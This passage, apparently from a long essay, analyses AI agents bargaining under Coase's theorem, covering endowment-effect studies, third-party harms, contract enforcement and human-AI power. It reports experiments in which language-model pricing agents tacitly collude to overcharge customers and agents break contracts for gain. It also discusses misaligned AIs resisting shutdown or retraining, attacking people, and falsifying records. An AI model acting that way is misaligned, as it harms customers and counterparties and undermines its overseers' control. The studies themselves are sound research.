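Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran an experiment with coffee mugs. They gave mugs to one group of students and asked for their selling prices, asked a second group for buying prices, and let a third group choose between a mug and cash. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers both had to decide between a mug and cash, so nearly all of the gap between sellers and buyers came from owning the mug. Wealth alone could explain the gap only if students spent about 60 cents of every extra dollar on mugs.

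They also tested whether transaction costs were preventing trades. In one class, 44 students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for known sums. Over three rounds, the students made all 33 trades that theory predicted. When they traded mugs under the same rules, they made only 9 of the 44 predicted trades over four rounds.

In a test closer to Coasean bargaining, 35 pairs of students haggled for as long as they liked. Of these, 29 pairs traded a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student. Only 7 pairs traded a chocolate bar, although about half should have done so if ownership made no difference.

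The gap between selling and buying prices tends to be larger for the things Krier wants agents to bargain over. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, Horowitz and McConnell (1999) collected 45 studies and found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices, though the median ratio was 2.6. The ratio was lowest for goods close to money and highest for health, safety and public goods. Using real money instead of hypothetical questions did not significantly reduce the ratio.

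Horowitz and McConnell suggest that the public might preserve roughly seven times as much land if it held the development rights than if it had to buy them from landowners. The estimate is very rough, because a few extreme results raise the average and a ratio of prices doesn't convert directly into acres. But it supports their broader point that if few rights change hands, deciding who holds them at the start may be one of the most important economic decisions.

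Critics have argued that the gap arises because the experiments confuse their subjects. Plott and Zeiler reported in 2005 that it disappeared for mugs when subjects received careful training and practice. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate this and still found a gap, even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* confirms Plott and Zeiler's result for mugs but reports that the same procedure leaves a lasting gap for lotteries. Confusion probably explains some of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it.

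Experience seems to matter more. In a 2003 field experiment by John List, described in Research Live's *New frontiers*, sports-card collectors received one of two souvenirs and could swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Among professional traders, 44% did, as did 47% of experienced amateurs but only 7% of novices. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good, and in more recent studies.

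Practice may help less with health. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that buying and selling prices converged for candy bars and mugs, but stayed apart for a reduction in health risk even in repeated markets. They explain the difference by noting that health, unlike a mug, has no close substitute. The family breathing the fumes likewise can't buy a replacement for clean air, and it has probably never sold clean air before.

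### Should an agent correct its user?

Krier observes that agents might correct the endowment effect, but leaves open whether people would want them to. Suppose the factory's gain rises to $40,000 and the family holds the right. An agent that reflects the family's reluctance to sell will ask for $50,000, so the fumes stop. An agent that ignores the effect of ownership will accept anything above $30,000, and might sell for $35,000. If the family's reluctance fades after the sale, it is $5,000 better off. If the reluctance lasts, the family is $15,000 worse off from a sale it did not want. The mug experiments don't show which is more likely, because they measured what people asked before a sale, not how they felt afterward.

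The right answer also depends on why people ask for more than they would pay. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. But Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults and found little evidence that people who were more averse to losses in gambles had larger gaps between their buying and selling prices for lottery tickets. They also found that people's selling prices were almost unrelated to their buying prices. An agent that knew only what its user would pay for something could not apply a standard correction to work out what she would accept for it.

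Caution could explain these results. A family that thinks clean air is worth between $30,000 and $50,000 will refuse to sell for less than $50,000, in case the higher figure is right. If so, an agent would do better to find out how the fumes would affect the family's health and then ask the family for its price again than to lower the price on its own.

Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, doubt that there is any bias to correct. They gave some students a water bottle and asked others what they would pay for one. Sellers wanted a median of £4 and buyers offered £1, yet both groups gave similar estimates of market prices. In another experiment, sellers asked for roughly what they thought an item of that quality should cost, while buyers wanted a bargain. Achtypi and colleagues add that when people trade gambles, whose average payout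 is known, sellers' prices tend to be closer to that payout than buyers' prices are. An agent that lowered its user's selling price might therefore be correcting the wrong side's price. Their explanation fits water bottles better than clean air, which has no shop price to guide sellers.

The case for correction is stronger when the stakes are small and the item is easy to replace, as with a parking space for one evening. For the air in someone's home, an agent could explain the gap and let the user decide, though this would use some of the attention that agents are supposed to save.

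An agent might also misjudge the user's reluctance to sell, even if it isn't trying to correct it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked language models for the lowest price they would accept and the highest they would pay for ordinary goods such as a ceramic mug. Every model tested gave a lower selling price than buying price, the opposite of the human pattern. The tests included small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and stronger models may answer differently. The tests also asked for the models' own prices, not a user's. Still, an agent that fell back on its own pricing habits when it didn't know the user's could sell her rights for too little.

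### Cash, inherited law and votes

One reply to the objection is to redistribute wealth first and then let people bargain. If each extra dollar raises the family's offer by 83 cents, a grant of $18,000 would raise that offer from $5,000 to $20,000, just enough to stop the fumes. The family could also spend the money on something it needed more, which is a good reason to prefer cash to a rule about air. But if the family did buy clean air, the factory would end up with the public grant. Giving the family the right to clean air would stop the fumes at the factory's expense.

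*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a more limited redistribution, based on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent receives the same amount of a virtual currency and uses it to bid for shared resources. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets make this possible because anyone who preferred another person's combination could have bought it at the same prices.

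If people can exchange this currency for dollars, a poor user may sell her allowance to pay the rent, much as Krier's farmer sells his pollution rights. If they can't, the allowance won't help the family pay a factory owner who wants dollars. The envy test also compares what people bought without accounting for what they needed. A family whose child has asthma might have to spend its whole allowance on clean air while its neighbours spend theirs on other things.

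Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power, or "agent wealth", to spend as they choose. In sensitive areas, he prefers this to having the government define essential services, which he thinks would bring back central planning. The allowance would help people who can't afford an agent. But in the fumes example, the family can't afford the price even though the negotiation costs nothing.

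A second reply, which Krier favours, is to keep existing legal rights and amend them by democratic vote. Deryugina and colleagues trace the law of nuisance, which governs harms between neighbours, to the 13th century, when King John ruled against a miller who had flooded another man's land. Centuries of cases give people some idea of what to expect, and Krier argues that constantly reopening basic property rights would discourage investment. But an old rule may reflect the wealth and power of earlier litigants more than any principle people would accept now.

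Amending the rules can also require a bargain. Deryugina and colleagues note that politicians often promise to compensate farmers when governments ban pesticides or tighten limits on farm pollution, and describe this as bargaining over the starting rights. If a legislature gave the family the right to clean air, it would have to decide whether to pay the factory for its lost $20,000. A cost-benefit study might not help, because the reform looks worthwhile if analysts use the family's $50,000 figure and wasteful if they use its $5,000 figure.

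Money can influence the vote too. The factory would spend up to $20,000 on lobbying to win the right, while the family could spend at most $5,000. If spending decides the contest, the factory wins for the same reason it would win the bargain. Krier admits that democratic systems are often slow and captured, and hopes that agents will improve them by learning citizens' views and representing citizens in policy debates. Under his proposal, agents must therefore help repair politics before people can trust it to set the terms on which agents bargain.

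Deciding some matters by equal votes removes this advantage more directly, if nobody can sell a vote. But the result depends on who may vote. If 30 families live near the fumes and 200 people elsewhere in town depend on the factory's wages, the neighbours would probably vote to stop the fumes, while the whole town would probably vote to allow them. Equal votes are most useful for deciding who holds the right at the start, because people can still trade afterwards. If the town gave the family the right to clean air and the factory's gain later rose to $60,000, the two could still agree on a price for allowing the fumes.

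### New rights over data and computing power

Inherited law helps least when a resource is new. Deryugina and colleagues point out that it is especially hard to tell who holds a right when courts have not yet ruled on that type of harm. Disputes over training data can have the same structure as the fumes example. Suppose an AI company would gain $2,000 from training a model on a novelist's books. The novelist would not license them for less than $5,000, but could pay only $500 to keep them out. Her books stay out if the company needs her permission, but go in if it may use any published work unless the author pays it not to.

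*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) favours the first rule. Authors would keep their exclusive rights and store their work in personal data enclaves, and their agents would license it on detailed terms. This would give the novelist a real choice, though perhaps not much income, because a company that can train on millions of other books has little reason to pay a high price for hers.

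Rights over data also may not solve the larger problem of excessive automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers a proposal in which workers own their training data and have agents that bargain with their employers over automation. It argues that this can't correct the problem, because the harm arises between firms and a deal between one firm and its workers doesn't address it. Workers might earn more from their data while firms automate just as much.

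It is usually clear who owns the machines that supply computing power, but people dispute whether anyone else should have a claim to a share of their capacity. A government could fund Krier's basic allowance through taxes, which would leave the owners' rights intact. In a Dworkin-style auction, whoever ran the system would have to decide which resources to include, and could leave out the most valuable ones. If a private platform ran the auction, it would make that decision in its terms of service, without a vote by users.

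Delay in setting rules favours whoever is already using the resource. Once a company has built products on people's data, it can argue that giving those people a new right takes away something it had, as farmers do when a government bans a pesticide. The public would then have to compensate the company or overrule it. It could have set the rule easily before anyone had invested.

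## The objection from people who are not party to the deal

A deal can suit everyone who signs it and still do more harm than good. Suppose a bar's agent and a brewery's agent agree to move deliveries to five in the morning, which leaves the two businesses better off by a total of 10 units. A nurse who sleeps above the alley is worse off by 15, so the three lose 5 overall. Both agents did their jobs correctly, because each served its own principal and neither was asked to serve the nurse.

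### Bringing the third person in

A defender of Coase would reply that the nurse should join the negotiation. The harmful deal would then fail no matter who held the right, because it is worth only 10 to the businesses, while she would want at least 15 to accept it and would pay up to 15 to prevent it. AI agents make this reply stronger than it was in 1960, when finding everyone within earshot might have cost more than the 5 at stake. Adding parties also makes agreement harder, but three parties should still be able to agree.

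The reply assumes that the third party knows about the deal, can put a price on it, and can pay or be paid. Often at least one of these assumptions is false.

People can't bargain over a harm they don't know about. If a dry cleaner pays its landlord for permission to store a solvent that slowly leaks into the groundwater, a family with a well nearby won't know to make a counteroffer. Agents could help by watching sensors and searching the public deal records that Krier wants, even for harms too small to be worth a person's time. But the cleaner and the landlord know the most about the leak, and it would cost them money if the family found out, so somebody outside the bargain would have to make them disclose it.

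Children depend on adults to bargain for them. In Krier's example, the family of a child with asthma charges a fee for a delivery truck's fumes. The parents set and receive the fee, although it is the child's asthma that the fumes affect. Most parents would ask for a high fee, but parents who are behind on the rent might settle for less than the child would later think acceptable. A separate agent could bargain for the child, though a court or some other guardian would have to tell it what to ask for.

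People who are not yet born can't bargain. Suppose a deal saves its parties $10,000 now and causes $1 million of damage in 100 years. At 5% interest, that damage is worth about $7,600 today, so the deal looks efficient. The parties could even put $7,600 in a fund that would grow to $1 million by then, and still be $2,400 ahead. But nobody alive can demand this of them, and somebody would have to keep the fund safe for a century. Without the fund, the people alive then bear the whole loss.

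An animal's suffering affects a bargain only to the extent that some person will pay to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, observe that many consumers will pay little to do so, and that industrial-scale mistreatment of farm animals is legal and common. A legislature could give a trustee rights to hold on the animals' behalf, but it would also have to decide when the trustee may sell those rights.

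### Sellers' agents and their customers

Collusion between sellers is the clearest case of a bargain at other people's expense, because economists can measure both the gain and the loss. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market in which language models set the prices of four competing firms. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The agents could see everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds but could not communicate.

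Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm maximized its profit in a single round, given the others' prices, all four would charge 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05. Lee's formulas imply that raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 increases the firms' combined profit by 0.48 a round and costs their customers 0.66. The customers lose more than the firms gain partly because some of them stop buying.

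Lee ran 20 simulations of 200 rounds for each mix of models. The table shows the average results over the last 50 rounds for some of these mixes. A score of 0% means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
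| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents did not compete, and their prices drifted so high that many customers left, which hurt both sides. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, where prices stayed at their opening level of 3.00 and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

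A cartel usually holds together by punishing members who cut their prices. In Lee's market, a firm that charged 1.50 while its rivals stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But after the first 30 rounds, the Claude and Gemini agents rarely changed their prices, and when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. They look more like sellers who have stopped trying to win customers than like an organised cartel. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, so a more capable agent might undercut its rivals for the higher profit, though it might also be better at recognising reasons not to.

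Mixing models in a market is not a reliable safeguard. The market with one of each model was almost competitive, but the evidence that mixing caused this weakens once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The market shared by Gemini and Claude produced the highest profits.

The way a firm sets up its agent matters too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most older pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a price every round and saw a round-by-round record of recent prices, including their rivals'. But prices fell towards the competitive level when a model revised its pricing plan only every 25 rounds, using a summary of its own profits. Shopping agents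 would create roughly this kind of market, since they would always find the lowest price. The experiment suggests that they wouldn't be enough to protect their users if all the sellers' agents kept prices high.

Patience can also help sellers keep prices high, because an impatient firm cares more about today's sales than about avoiding a price war. In one experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent told to maximise only its immediate profit undercut a more patient rival, which made high prices harder to sustain. If agents are more patient than people, as *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts, landlords' agents might find it easier to keep rents up.

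There is also evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations shared a local market, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not after only one did. That software was older than today's language models, so the study supports the general worry better than it supports any forecast about particular agents.

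The Coasean remedy fits this case badly. Customers in Lee's market could in theory pay the sellers at least 0.48 a round to charge competitive prices and still be up to 0.18 better off. But they would be paying for something competition is supposed to give them for free, and other sellers would have a reason to raise prices in the hope of a similar payment. The customers also have no negotiation to join, because the sellers' agents never talked to each other.

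That silence is also a problem for the courts, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Current American cases mostly involve firms whose connection is easier to see. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and a federal court has let a group of states pursue their own claims against the company and three landlords. A Justice Department official advised firms to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. That check would identify landlords who pool data through one program, but not four separate agents that only watch each other's public prices.

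Changing the sellers' incentives may work better than warning their agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on agents running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and a new competitor that entered at random pushed them lower still. These results are preliminary, and a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price before calculating damages.

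### When agents bargain for themselves

The agents in these markets worked for firms. If an agent pursued its own goals instead, people might have to bargain with it over things they now control.

A formula that John Nash published in 1950 gives a standard benchmark for such a bargain. Suppose humans and AIs can produce a total of 100 together, such as the output of an economy, and must agree on how to divide it. If they fail to agree, each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is *d*ₕ for the humans and *d*ₐ for the AIs. Nash's solution is the division that maximises

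(*x* − *d*ₕ)(100 − *x* − *d*ₐ),

where *x* is the amount the humans receive. He showed that no other rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats sides in identical positions identically, it does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and it gives the same answer if someone removes options that the sides would not have chosen anyway. When the total can be divided freely, the formula gives each side its disagreement payoff and half of whatever is left, so

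*x* = (100 + *d*ₕ − *d*ₐ)/2.

If the humans could get 40 without a deal and the AIs 20, the humans receive 60. If the humans could get only 5 and the AIs 60, the humans receive 22.5. Both deals are efficient because they use the full 100, and both are voluntary in the sense that each side does better than it would without a deal. The humans receive 37.5 less in the second case purely because of what each side would get if talks broke down.

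| Total | Humans without a deal | AIs without a deal | Humans with a deal | AIs with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 60 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| 175 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 115 |

The last row shows how growth could make up for a weak position. If the total rose to 175 while the disagreement payoffs stayed at 5 and 60, the humans would again receive 60, but their share would be about a third of the total instead of three-fifths. That might satisfy someone who cares about living standards, but not someone who cares about who controls the future.

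The formula is a benchmark rather than a prediction, because it assumes that both sides know the disagreement payoffs, bargain equally well and can rely on the deal. Either side might also try to gain by sending a tougher negotiator. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that this is easier with AI agents than with human ones, because a principal can choose its agent's goals. In the first case, the human side would receive 65 if its agent bargained as if that side could get 50 without a deal. If the AIs' agent then bargained as if the AIs could get 55 without one, the two claims would total 105 and there would be no deal, even though a deal would be worth 40 more than the two sides could really get on their own.

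### What people could still withhold

The AIs' disagreement payoff depends on how much they can do without people. In their chapter, Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may work better with each other than with humans, perhaps because they are better at monitoring partners that act at superhuman speed. They might also cheat in ways that people can't detect. If AIs can run factories, laboratories and supply chains without people, they lose less when talks with humans fail, so the formula gives them more.

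This ability would probably grow gradually, giving people some time to notice and respond. Different AIs' goals may also conflict with each other as much as with ours. The results from Lee's markets don't suggest that today's smaller models coordinate well in general. Gemini and Claude agents settled on profitable prices without communicating, but four copies of GPT never settled on prices at all.

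The humans' disagreement payoff could fall even if no AI sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers receive around 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Workers can strike, customers can boycott a company, and governments that rely on taxes from people's work have a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably satisfied. If AIs do the work, strikes put less pressure on employers, wages no longer pay for consumption, and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

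People can lose leverage gradually, through deals that each seem reasonable. When a firm lets an AI choose its suppliers, the firm saves money and the AI's developer earns a fee. Apart from any effect on displaced workers, each such deal slightly reduces how much the economy depends on people, which harms everyone who relied on that dependence for leverage. Like the deal that woke the nurse, these deals can benefit the parties while harming people outside them, but the harm is spread over a whole society and may not appear for years. A firm that refuses to make such deals may lose business to one that accepts them.

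Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by today's standards but control a shrinking part of the economy, roughly as in the last row of the table. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second is much worse, but it does not necessarily follow from the first. Whether it happens depends largely on who owns those resources. A person who loses a job but owns shares in a power station still has something to withhold, at least while the law protects the shares. Most people own few such assets, so their welfare would depend heavily on redistribution.

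*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted technical progress with a gradual loss of human power. Rapid progress is easy to believe in now, but it is less clear that voters and governments would stay passive while they could still tax AI profits or restrict what AIs may own. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the companies that gain from automation will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would act before those companies became too influential.

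### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose to make peaceful bargaining more attractive by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They are concerned with AIs whose goals differ from people's. Under present law, a company owns such an AI and would want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to strike first.

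In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have seized by attacking at the start.

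The model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein note that including it would generally raise the number of trades needed. It can also mean that no number is enough. If each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the two sides would need about 80 trades a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000, which is easy to reach if billions of contracts are possible. But the gain of 3 per trade has to be what an AI gains from trading with people beyond what it could gain by trading with other AIs, and that difference may be much smaller than 3.

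Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. Trade in land or metals would help only until the AIs had bought what they wanted, so in the long run human work must keep some value. They think comparative advantage could preserve that value even if AIs became better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour either to produce design work worth 1,000 or to make 10 repairs. Each repair then costs it 100 in lost design work, so a person who needs a whole hour for one repair can charge up to 100.

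This works only while AI labour is scarce. If another copy of the AI costs 20 an hour to run and makes 10 repairs in that time, each repair costs 2, so the person can't charge more than 2. The person may still gain from trade, but not enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that companies can copy AI systems for the price of the computing power, so the assumption of scarcity is the weakest step in the case for lasting peace through trade.

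Evidence from human history gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the two groups in each case have roughly equal abilities, and neither could expect to be able to do without the other soon.

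Rights would also strengthen the AIs' bargaining position, because an AI that can own property and sign contracts with other AIs has more to fall back on when talks with humans fail. If this raised the AIs' disagreement payoff from 20 to 50 while the humans' stayed at 40, the humans' share of a total of 100 would fall from 60 to 45. Humans would get 60 again if the extra trade raised the total to 130. People might reasonably accept a smaller share in return for a lower risk of war, but they would need to trust the AIs to keep to the law afterwards. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines could deter an AI with property because it has something to lose. But fines deter only those who expect to be caught, and human societies also rely on most people wanting to follow the rules.

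### Warnings from aligned agents

Some people who expect AIs to share their users' goals think that gradual disempowerment would largely correct itself. If a proposed change would take away a shareholder's control of the company, her agent would warn her and she would vote against it. Wanting to keep her own power would be enough, so she wouldn't need to cooperate with anyone else or care about humanity as a whole. On this view, people lose control by accident only if they fail to ask for advice or their agents mislead them.

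This reply is strong when the person who makes the decision also bears the loss, but weaker when someone else does. The bar's agent could predict exactly how much sleep the nurse would lose and still advise the bar to accept, because the bar gains. Likewise, a manager might learn that people would lose their influence over the economy if every firm handed its decisions to AIs. Her agent could correctly add that if her firm alone held back, it would go bankrupt and change nothing.

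Warnings could still help such people act together. The nurse has an agent too, and if thousands of agents told their users about the same danger, the users could vote for a common rule, though they would have to do so while their votes still had influence. Aligned agents might also leave most people without control even if some humans keep it, since the agents of a few large shareholders could faithfully help them take power from everyone else.

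### Making somebody answer for the harm

The law can protect a third party by letting her sue afterwards. If the bar and the brewery expected to pay the nurse 15, they would drop a deal worth 10. If they thought she had only an even chance of winning, they would expect to pay 7.5 and go ahead. The court would then have to award more than 20 to deter them.

First, though, she has to know whom to sue. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets depend on legal identities, which AI agents lack. A company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, but no equivalent exists for software that signs contracts. One solution is to link every agent to a registered person or firm that is legally responsible for what it does. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an agent told only to "make $1 million" could do many things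 nobody foresaw. Hadfield and Koh think new liability rules may be necessary.

The other solution is to treat the agent as a legal person, as the law does with corporations. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If it held only 6, it could make a deal worth 10, cause a loss of 15, hand over that 6 and still come out 4 ahead. Requiring it to hold at least 15 in assets or insurance would remove that profit when the injured person is certain to win. Legal personhood could therefore protect third parties as well as give AIs a reason to trade, but only if the law based the minimum on the harm an agent could do rather than the size of its deals.

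Records and licences could prevent some harm before anyone had to sue. A register of past conduct would let people avoid an agent that had caused damage, though Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might falsify their records, and that a permanent blacklist could be too harsh on an agent that broke a contract by accident. Governments could also require special training for agents in areas such as finance, or restrict them to approved platforms that monitor them. Such platforms might be the most practical way to deal with sellers' agents that keep prices high without communicating, because a platform could test the agents against each other before they deal with customers. Regulators would need to test combinations of agents as well as single ones, since in Lee's experiment two Gemini agents and two Claude agents earned more together than four Gemini agents or four Claude agents did.

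## Whether AI agents can make binding agreements

A deal is worth little if either side gains by breaking it, so the people who sign it need protection from each other. Suppose a factory owner has the right to make noise, and running the factory for a night is worth 100 to him. His neighbour agrees to pay him 125 for a quiet night. If she pays in the evening, he can keep the 125 and run the factory anyway, for a total of 225. If payment is due in the morning, she can have her quiet night and then refuse to pay. Neither wants to go first, so the factory runs, even though the deal would have left both better off.

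AI agents do break agreements for their own gain. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models play a caterer or its customer over 11 weeks that alternated between payment and delivery. No court or referee enforced the contract. Each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all told to maximise their own gain, broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food, and ended with 366 on average, compared with 344 for a customer that kept the contract. The models did not cheat less when contracts were easier to fulfil.

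Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the models also earned less, and as caterers they earned much less than the honest program did. A user therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction, unless other people's agents can tell whether it is there.

### What somebody has to observe

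Krier expects escrow and reputation to settle small cases, with courts as a backstop. Software also allows contracts that execute automatically and agents whose code the other side can read. Each of these mechanisms works only if someone can observe the relevant facts.

| Method | What somebody must observe | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The terms, the breach, and who answers for the agent | The breach costs less than a lawsuit or leaves no evidence |
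| Escrow | Whether the condition for payment has been met | Cheating is worth more than the money held |
| Reputation | What the same agent did in earlier deals | A cheat can start again under a new name |
| Automatic contract | A digital record of the event | The event is physical and the sensor is wrong |
| Inspectable code | The program that is really running | The owner can act without the program |

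With escrow, the neighbour gives her 125 to a third party in the evening, and the owner receives it in the morning if a noise meter shows a quiet night. He keeps the factory shut because 125 is more than the 100 he would earn by running it. If a rush order raised that 100 to 140, he would run it, and she would get her money back but be kept awake. A deposit of 50 from him, payable to her if he broke the deal, would solve this, because cheating would then cost him 175 to earn 140. Both of them still have to trust the meter, since he could muffle it and she could make noise beside it.

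With reputation, an agent that breaks an agreement risks losing future business rather than a deposit. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where each player gains by letting the others down. In the simplest, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 10 on average to each player. Cheating in the first round is worth only 7 if neither player cooperates afterwards, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

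The models scored 7% on a scale from 0% (universal cheating) to 100% (full cooperation) when they played once with nothing to bind them. Repeated play with the same partner raised the score to 59%, and enforceable contracts raised it to 80%. When partners changed every round and could see each other's records, the score was 32%, and it fell to 23% when the records also covered the partners' earlier partners. The models punished agents that had just cheated, but they cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. Newer models may read records better, but for now these results only weakly support relying on reputation, especially when an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start another in seconds.

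If AI agents can inspect each other's code, each can run a program that keeps a deal only if the other's program contains the same rule. An agent built to cheat would fail the inspection and get no deal. But the inspector must know that the program it sees is the one running, and that this program controls the outcome. For example, a factory owner could display an honest agent that agrees to keep the machines off, then start them by hand.

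### Contracts without a middleman

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme thesis that sets out the hope for "faithful representatives", presents an optimistic view in which agents make contracts with each other at scale and without intermediaries. This would also answer Rothschild's worry about platforms, because two agents could find each other, negotiate and check each other's promises without going through a company that sets the rules and fees. The programme has nearly £50m in funding and includes a physical test site in the UK where agents will trade, make payments and operate machines.

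The thesis relies on two technologies. Programmable cryptography lets a party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and can certify which program is running. The hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees, while the cryptography is still too slow for many uses, so under the thesis, agents would start with low-value deals on secure hardware. With these tools, an agent could show another its code, prove that it had erased its memory, or give up some of its options. A borrower could let a lender's agent read her financial history and then get proof that the agent had erased it. The proof would cover only the machine that gave it, so the data would have to stay inside that machine from the start.

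Agents can already write contracts of this kind. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview about work ARIA funded, the researcher Samuele Marro describes language-model agents that negotiate an agreement and then turn it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out the terms automatically. Marro says that nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement. That may be true of the program, but a smart contract that releases 125 when a meter reads "quiet" will also release it if someone has covered the meter with a blanket. Bargains over noise and fumes therefore depend on authentic sensor readings. The thesis raises the question of how an agent could know that a reading is authentic, and describes parts of the research field that might answer it as almost non-existent.

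The thesis also treats cooperation between agents as separate from giving them the right goals, and ARIA hopes to make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. If that works, misaligned agents could make binding deals too. ARIA itself worries that agents that learn cryptography might form cartels against people. The sellers in Lee's market had no way to promise each other high prices, and these tools might give them one.

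### Investments that nobody can prove

Some promises concern things that both parties can see but neither can prove to an outsider. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier that can spend $8,000 adapting a machine to one customer, which raises the machine's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will take it because the alternative is nothing. A supplier that foresees this won't adapt the machine, and the two will miss out on a joint gain of $4,000.

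A contract can solve this without anyone having to prove anything to a court. Suppose the customer has an option to buy at $15,000 and no right to make any other offer. The customer will use the option only if the supplier has adapted the machine, so the supplier adapts it and earns $7,000. But if the customer may let the option lapse and then make a lower offer, the supplier loses this protection.

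Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game. Sellers adapted the machine in all 288 games where the contract ruled out a new offer, but in none of the 864 games with no contract, a non-binding reference price, or an option that the buyer could renegotiate. These results hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, the renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% of pairs to 67.2%, perhaps because people treat a price in a contract as something they are owed. The comparison is between two separate studies, but it suggests that some contracts work among people partly because of a sense of fairness that agents don't act on.

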